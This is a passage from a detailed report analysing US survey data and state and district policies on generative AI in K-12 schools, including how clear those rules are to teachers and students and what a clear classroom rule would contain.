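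The survey's date explains little of the gap. Educators for Excellence finished its fieldwork in February 2025, and the trends in CDT's and Education Week's figures suggest that a later survey should find more clarity and an earlier one might find less. But even at the end of 2023, 21% of Education Week's respondents did not say that their district lacked a clear policy.

The response scale can easily produce a difference this large. In the Educators for Excellence survey, counting "somewhat clear" along with "very clear" doubles the result from 23% to 48%. Adding an answer stronger than "very clear" would have lowered the share choosing the top answer. When Gallup asked about adapting curriculum materials, about a quarter of the teachers who chose "very clear" or "extremely clear" chose "extremely clear". If the 23% had split the same way, about 6% of teachers would have called their AI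 policy extremely clear. The match with the AI Index figure is a coincidence and isn't evidence of where that figure came from, but a survey of the same teachers could have found 6% if its scale had included one more answer.

The surveys also differ widely in what teachers count as a policy. In the Educators for Excellence survey, 74% of teachers said their school had one, close to the 69% in CDT's survey who could say whether their school permitted or banned AI. When Ipsos asked more than a year later about a formal policy on student use, only 33% said their school had one. Teachers seem to count an informal understanding of what their school allows as a policy unless they are asked about a formal one.

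This affects the clarity figure because the share of all teachers with a very clear policy is the share with a policy multiplied by the share of those who find it very clear. In the Educators for Excellence survey, that is 74% × 31%, or 23%. Replacing the 74% with Ipsos's 33% gives about 10%, so asking about formal policies could shrink the gap with the AI Index's 6% from 17 points to about four. This calculation assumes that teachers with formal policies find them no clearer than other teachers find theirs. They probably do find them clearer, which would put the result somewhat above 10%.

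A difference in how many schools have AI policies could explain the gap only if the 6% is a share of all teachers. If it is a share of teachers whose schools have a policy, as Constantin reported, the comparable figure is 31%, and the gap grows to 25 points. Policy numbers couldn't explain that gap, because both figures would already exclude schools without a policy. This makes it harder to believe that the 6% covers only teachers with a policy, though a demanding enough question could produce 6% on either base.

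The word "comprehensive" would make the question demanding in this way. For each of the ten tasks in Gallup's survey, fewer than one in ten teachers had formal guidance, so the share with formal guidance on all ten must also be below about one in ten. Gallup asked only about teachers' own use of AI, and a comprehensive policy might have to cover students' work as well. If teachers took the word to mean that the written rules cover most of what they and their students do with AI, a result of about 6% would be expected from Gallup's figures.

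## What administrators, students and parents report

District offices describe the situation much more favourably than teachers do. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by CoSN, the professional association of school technology leaders, found that 79% of districts had guidelines on AI, up from 57% a year earlier.

### What districts count as guidelines

CoSN emailed a 45-question survey to district technology leaders on 14 January 2026, also made it available through a public link, and closed it at the beginning of March. It kept one reply per district, from the most senior respondent, which left 607 districts in 44 states. CoSN's stated margin of error of 4% would fit a random sample of that size, but the leaders chose whether to take part, and those whose districts had just finished their AI rules may have been more willing to answer.

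CoSN's 79% is everyone who did not choose "No guidelines for Gen AI" from a list of policies. Leaders could choose more than one:

| Where the district has put its AI guidelines | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | 38% | 56% |
| Academic integrity rules | 32% | 46% |
| A new policy specific to AI | 19% | 38% |
| Data privacy rules | 18% | 34% |
| Rules for adopting teaching materials and technology | 12% | 19% |
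| No guidelines | 43% | 21% |

At least 41% of districts therefore have guidelines but no separate AI policy. Most of these districts have presumably added guidance on AI to an older document, usually the acceptable use policy, which sets the conditions for using a school's devices and network. A teacher might learn from it which chatbots students may open on a school laptop, but not what to do about a suspicious essay. Fewer than half of districts had addressed AI in their academic integrity rules.

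CoSN reports in its key findings that 79% of districts have "AI guidelines", which it calls "AI policies" in its summary. It takes the increase as a sign of "growing clarity around AI's role in education". The large increase shows that more districts have rules, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone finds them clear.

Only 1% of CoSN's districts said they banned AI, in both 2025 and 2026, whereas 39% of the high school and district administrators in the College Board's June 2025 survey said they did not allow students to use it. Both figures could be roughly right, because CoSN asked about the district's approach to AI in general. A district that gives its staff a chatbot but forbids students to use one would probably say that its approach depends on the use case, as 49% of CoSN's districts did.

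### What principals and other school leaders report

In the College Board's June 2025 results, 28% of administrators said that teachers, departments or grade levels set the rule on AI. That is nearly half only of the 60% whose schools allow AI, and a third of that 60% have no policy at all. The College Board's summary, *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging*, nevertheless says that nearly half of schools leave decisions to individual teachers or departments even when policies exist.

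According to the research organisation Child Trends, 31% of public schools had a written policy on students' use of AI in December 2024. The figure comes from the School Pulse Panel, a monthly, nationally representative survey by the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). Another 18% of schools were planning a policy and 30% had no plans for one. The remaining 21% presumably didn't know or gave some other answer. High schools were the most likely to have a policy, at 43%, compared with 29% of middle schools and 27% of elementary schools.

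NCES reported that 69% of school leaders had a favourable view of teachers using AI, so hostility to it doesn't seem to explain why so few schools had written anything down. Child Trends' *Most Schools Don’t Teach AI Ethics to All Students*, which uses the same December survey, reports that only 14% of leaders said all their students learned about the ethical use of AI, while 44% said none did.

Project Tomorrow cites the federal 31% as the share of districts with "a formal AI policy or set of guidelines", but the federal panel surveyed schools and asked about written policies for students. A school-level figure is more useful for judging what teachers say. High schools tend to be larger than elementary schools and are more likely to have a policy, so the share of teachers working under a written student policy was probably somewhat above 31%.

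RAND's surveys of principals suggest that the rules spread quickly. In *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, Kaufman, Woo and colleagues analysed answers from 3,631 public school principals in spring 2024, weighted to represent the country. The survey asked whether the school or district had provided "any policy or guidance" on how AI tools, including ChatGPT, could be used. Only 18% said it had provided any to anyone. Fourteen percent reported guidance for teachers, 10% for students and 5% for other staff. A further 23% said a policy was in development.

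In spring 2025, 45% of principals told RAND that their school or district had a policy on AI use, according to eSchool News. The 2024 and 2025 questions may not have been identical, but the increase is plausible. The share would have reached 41% if every principal who reported a policy in development in 2024 had one a year later.

The most recent of these studies, *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), surveyed more than 1,200 K-12 principals about policies, training and AI tools. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, which published the paper, reports that most principals had no written AI policy, although schools overwhelmingly allowed AI "with guidelines" and few banned it. Many schools must therefore be relying on unwritten guidelines, or on guidelines that the principal doesn't regard as an AI policy. Teachers were using generative AI in 90% of schools by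 2025, but only 64% of schools had offered any training on it.

### Where "half of schools" comes from

The AI Index reports that half of middle and high schools have an AI policy, which is higher than the federal figure for either type of school. The difference is probably because the Index figure comes from Gallup's 2025 survey of young people.

Gallup ran the survey with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. Axios' *Gen Z is still anxiously using AI* (2025) describes it as a web survey of nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28, conducted from 6 to 13 March 2025. Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z*, which gives the full results, reports that 49% of students said their school did not have clear policies on AI. Another 28% said AI was explicitly permitted, which leaves about 23% at schools with a policy that doesn't permit it. That matches the chapter's 22%, allowing for rounding.

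The figures of 28% of schools permitting AI and 22% prohibiting it are probably shares of all schools, because they add up to the chapter's "about half". But Stanford HAI introduces them with the words "Of that", as if they were shares of the schools with a policy. In that case, only 14% of all schools would permit AI and 11% would prohibit it, and half of the schools with policies would do neither, which is hard to imagine. Boston nevertheless repeats the literal reading in *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the Index, writing that "of those" schools with policies, 28% allow AI and 22% prohibit it.

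Students' answers are an imperfect way to count schools with AI policies. Large schools carry more weight, as they do in a survey of teachers. A student whose English teacher forbids ChatGPT may mistake this for a school policy, while a student who missed the announcement of a real policy may say there isn't one. These errors partly cancel out, but in December 2024 school leaders reported written policies in only 29% of middle schools and 43% of high schools. So although half of students say their school has a policy, half is probably too high an estimate of the share of schools that had a written one at that time.

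The figure was also out of date within weeks of the Index's publication. Gallup repeated the survey in late February and early March 2026. In April, Education Week reported that nearly three-quarters of K-12 students in the new survey said their school had rules on using AI for schoolwork, up from 51%. About 44% of the 1,572 people surveyed, or roughly 690, were school students aged 14 to 18. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four points, so a rise of 23 points is too large to be due to chance. The newer survey had been out for five months when Constantin wrote in September that only half of schools had a policy.

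Education Week also reported that 65% of students said their school allowed AI for assignments, up from 55% in 2025. Both figures are probably shares of the students who reported a policy. The 55% can't be a share of all students, because only 28% of them said in 2025 that their school permitted AI, but 28% is 55% of the 51% who reported a policy that year. On that basis, about 48% of all students said in 2026 that their school allowed AI, up from 28% in 2025.

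### How clear students find the rules

The Index's two figures on clarity for students come from the same 2025 survey. In that survey, 51% of students reported that their school had a policy, and 36% of those students, or about 18% of all students, called it "extremely clear."

This is low, but "extremely clear" is a demanding description. If Gallup gave students the same five answer choices it later gave teachers on other subjects, students who found the policy only "very clear" are among the other 64%. Young workers in the survey were worse off, since 55% said their employer had no rules on AI and only 11% called its rules extremely clear. If that 11% is a share of all workers, students were more likely than workers to have extremely clear rules.

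The 47% who had wanted to use AI but were unsure whether they could may include students who were unsure about only one assignment. A student may know that the school allows AI for brainstorming and still hesitate to use it to translate a source. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how many students are usually guessing, though Constantin's article suggests it does. It also doesn't conflict with the 36%, since a student could belong to both groups.

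Project Tomorrow's survey during the 2024–25 school year found more uncertainty. K-12 Dive reports that 61% of students in grades 6 to 12 did not know or were unsure whether there were policies on using AI for schoolwork. At most 39% could therefore have said their school had a policy, compared with 51% in Gallup's survey. Project Tomorrow included sixth graders, who are about 11 and whose schools are less likely to have a policy. It also relied on schools that signed up, while Gallup surveyed individuals. These differences might explain a gap of 12 points or more, but neither result is precise enough to show how many students knew the rules.

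Project Tomorrow found that 70% of parents were either unfamiliar with their school's AI policies or unsure about them. This is not directly comparable with the students' 61%, because a parent can know that a policy exists without knowing what is in it. Some parents' schools will also have had no policy. Many teachers were not having the classroom conversations that might inform families. In Project Tomorrow's survey, 53% of teachers said they had not discussed AI with their students at all, and only 18% had asked students how they used it outside school.

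By early 2026, students were more likely to know that their school had an AI policy. In the Walton Family Foundation's *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI*, 74% said their school had one and 19% were not sure, so at most about 7% said it had none. Gallup's question did not measure how well the 74% understood the rules, or whether the rules were the same in each class. In the same survey, 41% of students believed that most of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they weren't supposed to.

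*How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) compares two other nationally representative surveys, in which teenagers described mixed or unclear expectations about using AI for schoolwork. This suggests that having a policy has not made expectations consistent. Britebound, a nonprofit that prepares students for work and further study, surveyed 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 online in October and November 2025. NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the nonprofit Common Sense Media between 30 April and 14 May 2026.

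Teachers do seem to be talking about the rules, however. In the Common Sense Media survey, the AI topic that teenagers most often discussed with teachers was when to use AI for schoolwork and when not to. If each teacher explains a different rule, even with more discussion students could understand clearly what each class allows without knowing of any school policy.

### Between the district office and the classroom

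At first sight, 79% of districts with guidelines and 6% of teachers with a clear policy can't both be right. The comparison is fairer when it is limited to surveys from about the same time. These are the results from the 2024–25 school year or close to it, starting with the district office:

| Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | 2025 | Any guidelines on generative AI | 57% |
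| District technology leaders (CoSN) | 2025 | A new policy specific to AI | 19% |
| Principals (RAND) | Spring 2025 | A school or district policy on AI use | 45% |
| School leaders (Child Trends) | December 2024 | A written policy on students' use of AI | 31% |
| Teachers (RAND) | Spring 2025 | A policy on AI | 34% |
| Students (Gallup) | March 2025 | A school policy on AI | 51% |

Timing accounts for a good part of the gap. If teachers were surveyed for the 6% figure during 2024–25, as seems likely, it should be compared with the district figure of 57%. The other 22 points come from districts that added guidelines later. The evidence for this explanation is strong, since principals surveyed by RAND and students surveyed by Gallup also reported steep increases within a year.

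The kind of rule matters even more. Only 19% of districts had a separate AI policy in 2025, and many teachers would take a "comprehensive" policy to mean a separate document. In the Educators for Excellence survey that winter, 31% of teachers with a policy called it very clear. If 19% of teachers had a separate AI policy and 31% of them found it very clear, about 6% of all teachers would have had a separate policy they found very clear. Several different calculations give about 6%, so this one doesn't establish what the original survey asked. But it does show that the offices and the teachers could both have answered accurately.

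There is also good evidence that rules fail to reach staff, although it is hard to say how often. In the EdWeek Research Center's December 2024 survey, 60% of educators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. Pat Yongpradit, who leads the AI guidance initiative TeachAI, told Education Week (2025) that the technology was "still very new" and that there was not necessarily "a lack of will". CDT similarly found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).

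RAND's 2025 results come closest to a direct test of whether teachers know about their schools' policies, because principals and teachers answered in the same season. The share reporting a policy was 11 percentage points lower among teachers than among principals. If both groups answered the same question, teachers were unaware of up to a quarter of the policies that principals knew about. If the teachers' question was narrower, for example about academic integrity alone, the true fraction was smaller. Only a survey that asked a district office and its own teachers about the same document could measure this properly.

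Rules that apply only to students are a weaker explanation. Such rules exist, and Ipsos found that the share of teachers reporting a formal policy was ten percentage points higher for student use than for teacher use. But in RAND's 2024 survey, principals were more likely to report guidance for teachers than for students. A teacher asked about "the school's AI policy" might well count either kind.

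Counting teachers instead of districts may even widen the gap. CoSN gives every district equal weight, and 69% of the districts in its sample have fewer than 6,000 students. Suppose nine small districts with 100 teachers each have no AI rules, and one large district with 2,100 teachers has them. Then 10% of the districts have rules, but 70% of the teachers work under them. Campos and Singleton found that larger districts do more on AI when policy, training, guidance and tools are counted together. If the same is true of guidelines alone, the share of teachers in districts with guidelines is higher than CoSN's percentage, and the other explanations have to account for a larger gap.

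### Richer and poorer schools

Several surveys have found a difference by wealth that the national percentages don't show. In spring 2024, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools told RAND that their school or district had provided some AI guidance, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. Kaufman and colleagues defined the lowest-poverty schools as those where fewer than a quarter of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunch, and the highest-poverty schools as those where at least three-quarters do. The ratio was about two to one whether the guidance was for teachers, students or other staff. Principals in the highest-poverty schools were also less likely to say that guidance was coming, so the researchers expected the gap to grow.

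Twenty-seven percent of principals in the highest-poverty schools said the lack of guidance had a major influence on whether or how they used AI in their own work, against 19% in the lowest-poverty schools. They were also more likely never to have sought any guidance on AI tools (37% against 23%). Teachers in poorer schools were less likely to use AI at all. But among those who used it to plan lessons, 25% in the highest-poverty schools, where guidance was scarcest, did so at least weekly, against 16% in the lowest-poverty schools.

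The College Board's December 2024 survey of Advanced Placement teachers found a gap of similar size. *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes* (Adair, Congiusta and colleagues, 2025) reports that teachers at public high schools with many low-income students were 13 percentage points more likely to say there was no policy on student use of AI than teachers at public high schools with few. Public high school teachers were 23 points more likely to say this than private high school teachers.

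Campos and Singleton found the opposite for private schools. On their index of AI integration, private and charter schools both scored lower than traditional public schools. The College Board, by contrast, surveyed only high school teachers of college-level courses, and a private school that offers such courses may be better organised than a typical one. The index covers training and tools as well as policy, so a private school could have a written policy and still score badly. For poorer schools, both studies' findings are in the same direction as RAND's.

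Early figures on training show a similar pattern. *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, an article from the California School Boards Association, reports that in RAND's fall 2023 survey of 231 districts, historically advantaged districts were the most likely to have trained teachers on AI or to plan to. Diliberti and colleagues add that urban districts were the least likely to provide such training. The AI Index, however, states that schools with AI policies are more likely to be in wealthier and more urban communities. These findings may both be true, because cities contain rich and poor schools, and a district can write a policy without training anyone.

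These figures all measure whether schools have rules or training, so they don't show that teachers in richer schools find their rules clearer. The Educators for Excellence results give some reason to doubt it, since suburban teachers were the least likely of the reported groups to call their policy very clear.

The Becker Friedman Institute reports that schools do more on AI where the principal believes it improves learning, teachers champion it and the budget is flexible. But the way these conditions are spread across schools does not explain why disadvantaged schools lag. District size accounts for more than a third of the gap between more and less disadvantaged schools, which is more than spending per student does.

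## What state guidance and local policies say

Most of the guidance and policy documents leave out what a teacher needs to judge a particular piece of work, which helps explain why teachers can find their own district's AI policy unclear.

### What states tell schools about cheating

At least 37 states and the District of Columbia had issued recommendations on AI for public schools when the education news site Chalkbeat (2026) published a review of them on 2 September. The review focused on their guidance about cheating, which teachers consistently name as a major concern. The documents range from short web pages to a 400-page publication in Illinois, but often have only a page or a few paragraphs on academic integrity. They have more on AI literacy, which means understanding how AI works and its risks, and on ways for teachers to save time.

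More than a third of states urge schools not to rely solely on software that claims to detect AI writing, citing studies that found it ineffective and prone to flagging students' genuine work. Many of them offer little beyond that except an acceptable use policy. California also gives districts a list of questions to consider when they write their own integrity rules. Paige Wyatt, a former English teacher, told Chalkbeat that administrators said plenty about generating lesson plans with AI but never helped with catching students who cheated.

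There is also no agreed definition of cheating. Chalkbeat asks whether students may use AI to outline an essay they write themselves, or to copy-edit. Some states' acceptable use policies draw some but not all of these distinctions. The article doesn't report how many states answer either question, so it supports only a general judgement that the guidance on cheating is thin.

States may have a good reason for saying so little. Justin Reich, a professor at MIT, told Chalkbeat that there was no evidence-based policy to recommend. "We do not know what to do," he said. But a rule can be clear without evidence that it works. Teachers could, for example, apply a ban on AI outlines consistently even if nobody knew whether it helped students learn.

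### Guidance that districts can ignore

Even detailed state guidance would bind few schools, because state guidance is largely nonbinding and leaves the rules to districts. That finding comes from the Expanding Computing Education Pathways (ECEP) Alliance, which works to broaden access to computing courses. Stanford HAI reports it in an AI Index chapter that ECEP helped to prepare. ECEP's project also found that state documents describe training teachers on AI as important, but that there are no state standards for training programmes or their funding. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI counts five states that have set money aside for such training.

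*Leading Through Uncertainty*, by Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault (2026) of the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), reports on a November 2025 survey of state education agencies that drew 29 replies from 28 states and territories. Twenty-seven of the 29 officials said their state had set out a vision for AI in schools or planned to, but only seven of the 28 states and territories had issued binding rules for districts or planned to. The researchers warn that agencies already active on AI were more likely to take part, so binding rules may be rarer nationally than the survey suggests.

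The number of states with AI guidance varies by source. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) put it at 35 at the end of August 2026, and Chalkbeat gave 37 a few days later. Playlab, an education technology organisation, lists 40 states and Puerto Rico as of September. According to K-12 Dive, the group AI for Education had already counted 34 states by October 2025, more than the 30 that Stanford HAI gives for January 2026. States seldom withdraw guidance, so the lists must define it differently. In Colorado and Arizona, for example, outside organisations published the guidance and the state education departments endorse it, so a strict list might leave both states out.

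On any of these counts the growth has been fast. In January 2024, Education Week (2024) knew of at least five states with guidance.

### States that require a policy

At least seven states require their districts to adopt an AI policy. K-12 Dive lists six. The seventh is Arkansas, where a 2025 law covers public bodies, including school districts, according to the Education Commission of the States (2026). The details below come from those two sources, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) and, for Maryland's deadline, Maryland Matters' *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*.

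| State | Deadline or year of law | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Start of the 2024–25 school year | A policy on use by students and staff for teaching and assignments; districts report it, and how they enforce it, to the state |
| Arkansas | 2025 law | A policy that defines authorised uses and leaves final decisions to a human employee |
| Ohio | 1 July 2026 | A policy on the use of AI |
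| Maryland | Autumn 2026 | A policy in line with state guidance; each district also names an AI coordinator |
| Idaho | 2026 law | A policy in line with a state framework |
| Virginia | 2026 law | A policy consistent with state guidance, which the school board must enforce |
| Oklahoma | Before the 2027–28 school year | A written policy on approved and prohibited teaching uses, data protection, openness with families and periodic review |

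If teachers answered the survey behind the 6% figure during 2024–25, Tennessee's was probably the only one of these requirements already in force. Repeating the survey in 2027 or 2028 would better test whether such laws make policies clearer.

Oklahoma's and Arkansas's laws are the most promising for a teacher marking an essay, because both require districts to define which uses of AI are allowed. Idaho, Maryland and Virginia tie district policies to state documents. If those documents contain as little about cheating as Chalkbeat found in most state guidance, a district could follow them fully and still not tell teachers what to do.

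### What Ohio requires

Ohio's law required the state education department to write a model AI policy by the end of 2025. It also requires every district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) and STEM school to "adopt a policy on the use of artificial intelligence" by 1 July 2026, and allows them to use the state's model. The law does not specify what a local policy must contain.

*Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), by the law firm KJK, also concludes that a district can comply by adopting the model word for word, and notes that the model has no enforcement mechanism. KJK sells help with writing AI policies, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the text of the law supports its reading. The firm is wrong to call Ohio the first state to require AI policies by law, since Tennessee's deadline came two years earlier. Government Technology reported that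 a district's own policy must be aligned with the state's model, but the section of the law that sets the deadline does not include that condition.

There seems to be no public count of how many districts met the deadline. Nearly three months after the deadline, *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) reported that each district was implementing the requirement in its own way. The legislature also told the education department to collect data on how districts and schools use AI, according to the Dayton Daily News. That work may eventually produce a count.

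Full compliance with the law might not change much for teachers. Worthington City Schools had already adopted a policy that leaves AI use to teachers' discretion, and the law doesn't seem to rule that out. Columbus City Schools adopted its policy in March 2026. KJK reports that the district made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service and does not authorise consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT for anything involving student information. A Columbus teacher can learn from these rules which chatbot may handle student records, but not how much help a student may have with an essay.

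### What district policies have in common

The broadest study of the documents themselves is the one Britten published in the education news outlet EdSurge in July 2026. It covers 122 districts and schools in 38 states. The researchers read public documents such as board policies, handbooks and websites, and placed each organisation on a five-level scale:

| Level | Approach | Share |
|---|---|---|
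| 1 | Encourages AI and teaches with it throughout | 3.3% |
| 2 | Has a formal framework that defines approved uses | 27.9% |
| 3 | Allows AI only when the teacher authorises it | 44.3% |
| 4 | Tightly restricts AI, with an emphasis on penalties for dishonesty | 17.2% |
| 5 | Prohibits AI or treats it as cheating | 7.4% |

Districts at the most common level typically require students to credit AI, forbid them to submit its work as their own, and leave the rest to teachers. The true share of policies that depend on the teacher is probably higher than 44%, because Level 4 also includes districts that allow AI only with a teacher's permission. If all Level 4 districts required that permission, the share would be 61%.

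Level 2 is the most useful to a teacher because it is the only one whose definition requires a published list or description of approved uses. Level 5 may be just as clear, but only while staff can tell what counts as AI. The other policies could still be clear in practice if every teacher set out the rules for every assignment, but a reader can't check that from district documents.

These shares may not represent the whole country. Britten calls the sample structured, and it covers 122 organisations in 38 states, or about three per state. Texas has an average level of 5.0, which is possible only if every Texas organisation in the sample prohibits AI. But Houston's school district, the ninth largest in the country, published a guidebook in 2024 that lets students use approved tools, so it was presumably not in the sample. The study also relies on published documents, so it probably misses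 districts that have published nothing.

Sixty-three percent of the organisations are in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% of all the organisations cite it in these documents, so at most about a quarter of those with state guidance cited it. Some may have used its ideas without saying so. Britten concludes that districts respond more reliably when guidance becomes a legal mandate, but gives no figures for this, and in July 2026 few mandates were old enough to test.

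Sixty-five percent of the policies name students as their main audience, 22% explicitly address both students and staff, and only one organisation has a policy mainly for staff. A teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot may help write a report on a pupil with a disability probably won't find the answer in most of them. Britten considers this a serious gap, because most of the districts the researchers worked with in 2026 had faced greater risks from misuse by staff than from cheating by students. Some employees had uploaded copyrighted teaching materials to personal AI accounts, or shared students' special education records without removing the names.

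Chalkbeat found that most of the ten largest districts were developing or had developed more specific policies against cheating with AI, and that half of the ten explicitly discourage using detection software.

### One essay under different rules

Suppose a 16-year-old has to write an essay at home about social class in *The Great Gatsby*. The student asks a chatbot for an outline, writes every paragraph alone, and then has the chatbot correct the grammar. The assignment comes from a report carried by the radio station WASK. Many students in the report said their first instinct would be to ask ChatGPT for help with "brainstorming". ChatGPT produces a list of essay ideas within seconds, with examples and quotations.

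The table applies six sets of rules to this essay. Mills Rodrigo describes the rules in Houston and in Orange County, Florida. TechSpot describes New York City's, and The American Prospect (2025) describes West Virginia's state guidelines. The Ohio wording is from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025), the model policy that districts may adopt unchanged. The last row uses TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, which offers wording for schools to adapt.

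| Rules | Outline | Grammar correction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City high schools | Not allowed | Not allowed | The district |
| West Virginia | Not allowed without approval | Not allowed without approval | Presumably the teacher |
| Houston, older students | Allowed with an approved tool, parental consent and the teacher's permission | Same conditions | The teacher |
| Orange County | Unsettled | Unsettled | The teacher |
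| Ohio model policy | Unsettled | Unsettled | The teacher |
| TeachAI sample | Apparently allowed | Apparently allowed | For the district to fill in |

New York City Public Schools has the only rule that decides the case without the teacher. High school students there may use only approved tools in supervised pilot or career-readiness programmes, and an ordinary English essay is not part of either. But the district says its restrictions apply to "student-facing" generative AI, which a family might take to mean the software a school provides and not a phone at home.

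West Virginia's guidelines leave decisions about AI use to others, but a student who has heard nothing must assume that AI is forbidden. The guidelines also require teachers to be "clear about when and how AI tools may be used", so a teacher who says nothing is violating them.

In Orange County, students may use AI for research but may not submit graded assignments that it produced. The *Gatsby* essay falls between the two because an outline isn't quite research, and the chatbot shaped the argument and changed some of the sentences but didn't produce the essay. The district makes teachers responsible for guidelines on classroom use, so two English teachers at the same school could reach opposite conclusions without breaking the policy.

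Houston's conditions specify who must agree, but give a teacher little help in deciding whether to agree. Its guidebook says students should use AI "judiciously", to add to their own knowledge and skills. A teacher could use that wording to defend the outline or to object to it. Charleston County in South Carolina has a similar problem. Its framework has students ask themselves whether a tool is safe, ethical and effective, so the student with the *Gatsby* essay must still decide whether the outline is ethical.

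Ohio's model policy comes closer to an answer: AI may support student work, "such as brainstorming or feedback", but must not replace it. An outline goes further than brainstorming because it puts the argument in order. A chatbot that writes the outline has replaced the most important part of an essay meant to teach students to build an argument, but very little of one meant to help them practise writing good paragraphs.

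The grammar step is even harder to judge. The model's definition of generative AI excludes grammar suggestions of the kind common in word processors. A chatbot can make the same suggestions, and the definition doesn't make clear whether the exclusion depends on the task or the software. The exclusion may not help the student, because the section on acceptable use bans all unapproved "tools", and the model's definition of an AI tool is broader than its definition of generative AI. Read strictly, the ban could even cover the grammar checker in an unapproved word processor. Students must also cite "AI-assisted work", but under the model, whether a corrected comma makes an essay AI-assisted depends on existing policies and the assignment.

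Bans have the same problem. Los Angeles announced a moratorium on generative AI for all students the same week New York announced its own rules. Klein (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that such bans are very difficult to carry out because companies are building the technology into many of the digital tools students already use. Grammarly, which many teachers approve, relies on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so a district that bans generative AI still has to decide whether the ban covers Grammarly.

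AI use also raises a legal question for some students with disabilities. KJK describes a federal appeals court case about a dyslexic student who dictated a topic, had a program such as ChatGPT generate the paper, and ran the result through Grammarly. He graduated with a 3.4 grade point average. The court held that he had been denied an appropriate education because the tools did the work without teaching him to read. The student with the *Gatsby* essay did much more of the work, but a policy that permits AI as an aid for disabled students needs to specify how much of the work it may do. Ohio's model policy doesn't specify this.

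### What a clear rule contains

A clear rule would let the student, the teacher and a parent reach the same answer about the *Gatsby* essay without consulting one another. A district or an English department could manage it in a few sentences:

*In essays written at home, students may use an approved chatbot to suggest an outline and to point out grammar mistakes. They may not use it to write or rewrite sentences. They must add a note saying what they used it for. A student who leaves out the note must add it, and one who submits sentences written by AI must rewrite the essay in class. Teachers may set a different rule for an assignment by stating it in the instructions; otherwise this one applies.*

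This invented rule works because it names both the task and the specific uses of AI, such as outlining and correcting grammar, instead of approving of AI that "supports" learning. Outlining with AI might be acceptable for an essay at home but not in an exam that tests planning, so a list of permitted uses that doesn't name the tasks would soon mislead someone. TeachAI's sample has this weakness because it allows AI to "help students organize thoughts and content", which seems to cover outlining, without distinguishing between kinds of assignment.

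Many policies require students to disclose AI use but don't describe how. A student told to "cite AI" may not know whether to name the program, save the conversation or mark the sentences that changed. Policies also need to state the consequences for breaking the rules. This matters to teachers at least as much as to students, because otherwise each teacher has to invent a response to the same offence. The consequences can be mild and still be clear. Whether they are fair and whether teachers can prove an offence are separate disputes.

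The last sentence of the rule specifies who decides and what happens if that person says nothing. Many real policies specify only who decides. Under Ohio's model, for example, teachers should state their expectations in course outlines and assignment instructions "when relevant", but a student whose teacher hasn't done so gets no definite answer about the outline.

A proposal in Manassas, Virginia, had most of these features. Sara Brescia, a school board member, wanted to allow AI only with a teacher's permission, require students to cite it, and punish violations with penalties up to expulsion. The board rejected the proposal in late July 2026. Lisa Stevens, another member, worried that it would burden teachers without giving them any way to identify AI writing. Brescia told Chalkbeat that the district's code of conduct still doesn't cover AI use. The proposal would have made it clearer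 who decides when students can use AI and what the penalties are, but teachers would still have had to decide whether to allow the *Gatsby* outline.

Precise wording has limits too. A chatbot asked to fix a comma may rewrite the whole sentence, and the student may not notice. The invented rule avoids this by allowing students to use a chatbot to find mistakes but not to correct them, so the student in the example would have broken it.

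### Whether teachers should decide

Districts have good reasons to leave these decisions to teachers. Under Ohio's model policy, appropriate use varies with the grade, the subject and the activity. An English teacher may want students to struggle with an outline, while a history teacher may care only whether they have understood the sources. In a programming class, working with an AI assistant may be the skill the teacher wants to teach. A single rule would be easy to remember, but it would often be wrong for a particular class.

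Rules also go out of date quickly. CRPE's *States and AI* (2026) reports that North Carolina updated its guidance 20 times in the two years after first publishing it. Few school boards could keep up with that, particularly in Ohio, where amending a policy takes the same kind of board vote as adopting it. A teacher, by contrast, can change an assignment's instructions the same day. Reich, quoted in Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*, compared writing a guide to AI in 2026 with writing one to aviation in 1905.

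Some district leaders doubt that AI needs its own policy and prefer to cover it in a general technology policy. Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association described their view to Stateline: "I don't have a calculator policy. Why would I have an AI policy?" The comparison is only partly convincing, because a calculator can't write a student's essay and maths teachers had years to agree on when students could use calculators.

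The usual reply is that students then meet a different rule in every class. Britten warns that students with enthusiastic teachers get a fundamentally different education from others in the same building. Students can often face conflicting rules even when most teachers agree. Suppose 80% of a school's teachers would allow AI to correct grammar, 20% would forbid it, and each student has six teachers chosen at random. The chance that all six have the same rule is 0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶, or about 26%, so roughly three-quarters of students would face conflicting rules. The true share would probably be lower, because teachers talk to one another and departments often settle on a common approach.

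Rules can differ between teachers and still be clear. Students already cope with teachers who treat late work differently, as long as each teacher explains the rule. The greater danger is that teachers explain nothing. Mills Rodrigo cites a Common Sense Media survey in which only 44% of teenagers said they had received guidance on when they could and couldn't use AI for coursework. If those answers are accurate, more than half of students had no explicit rule from anyone, and teachers who were left to set the rules often hadn't done so.

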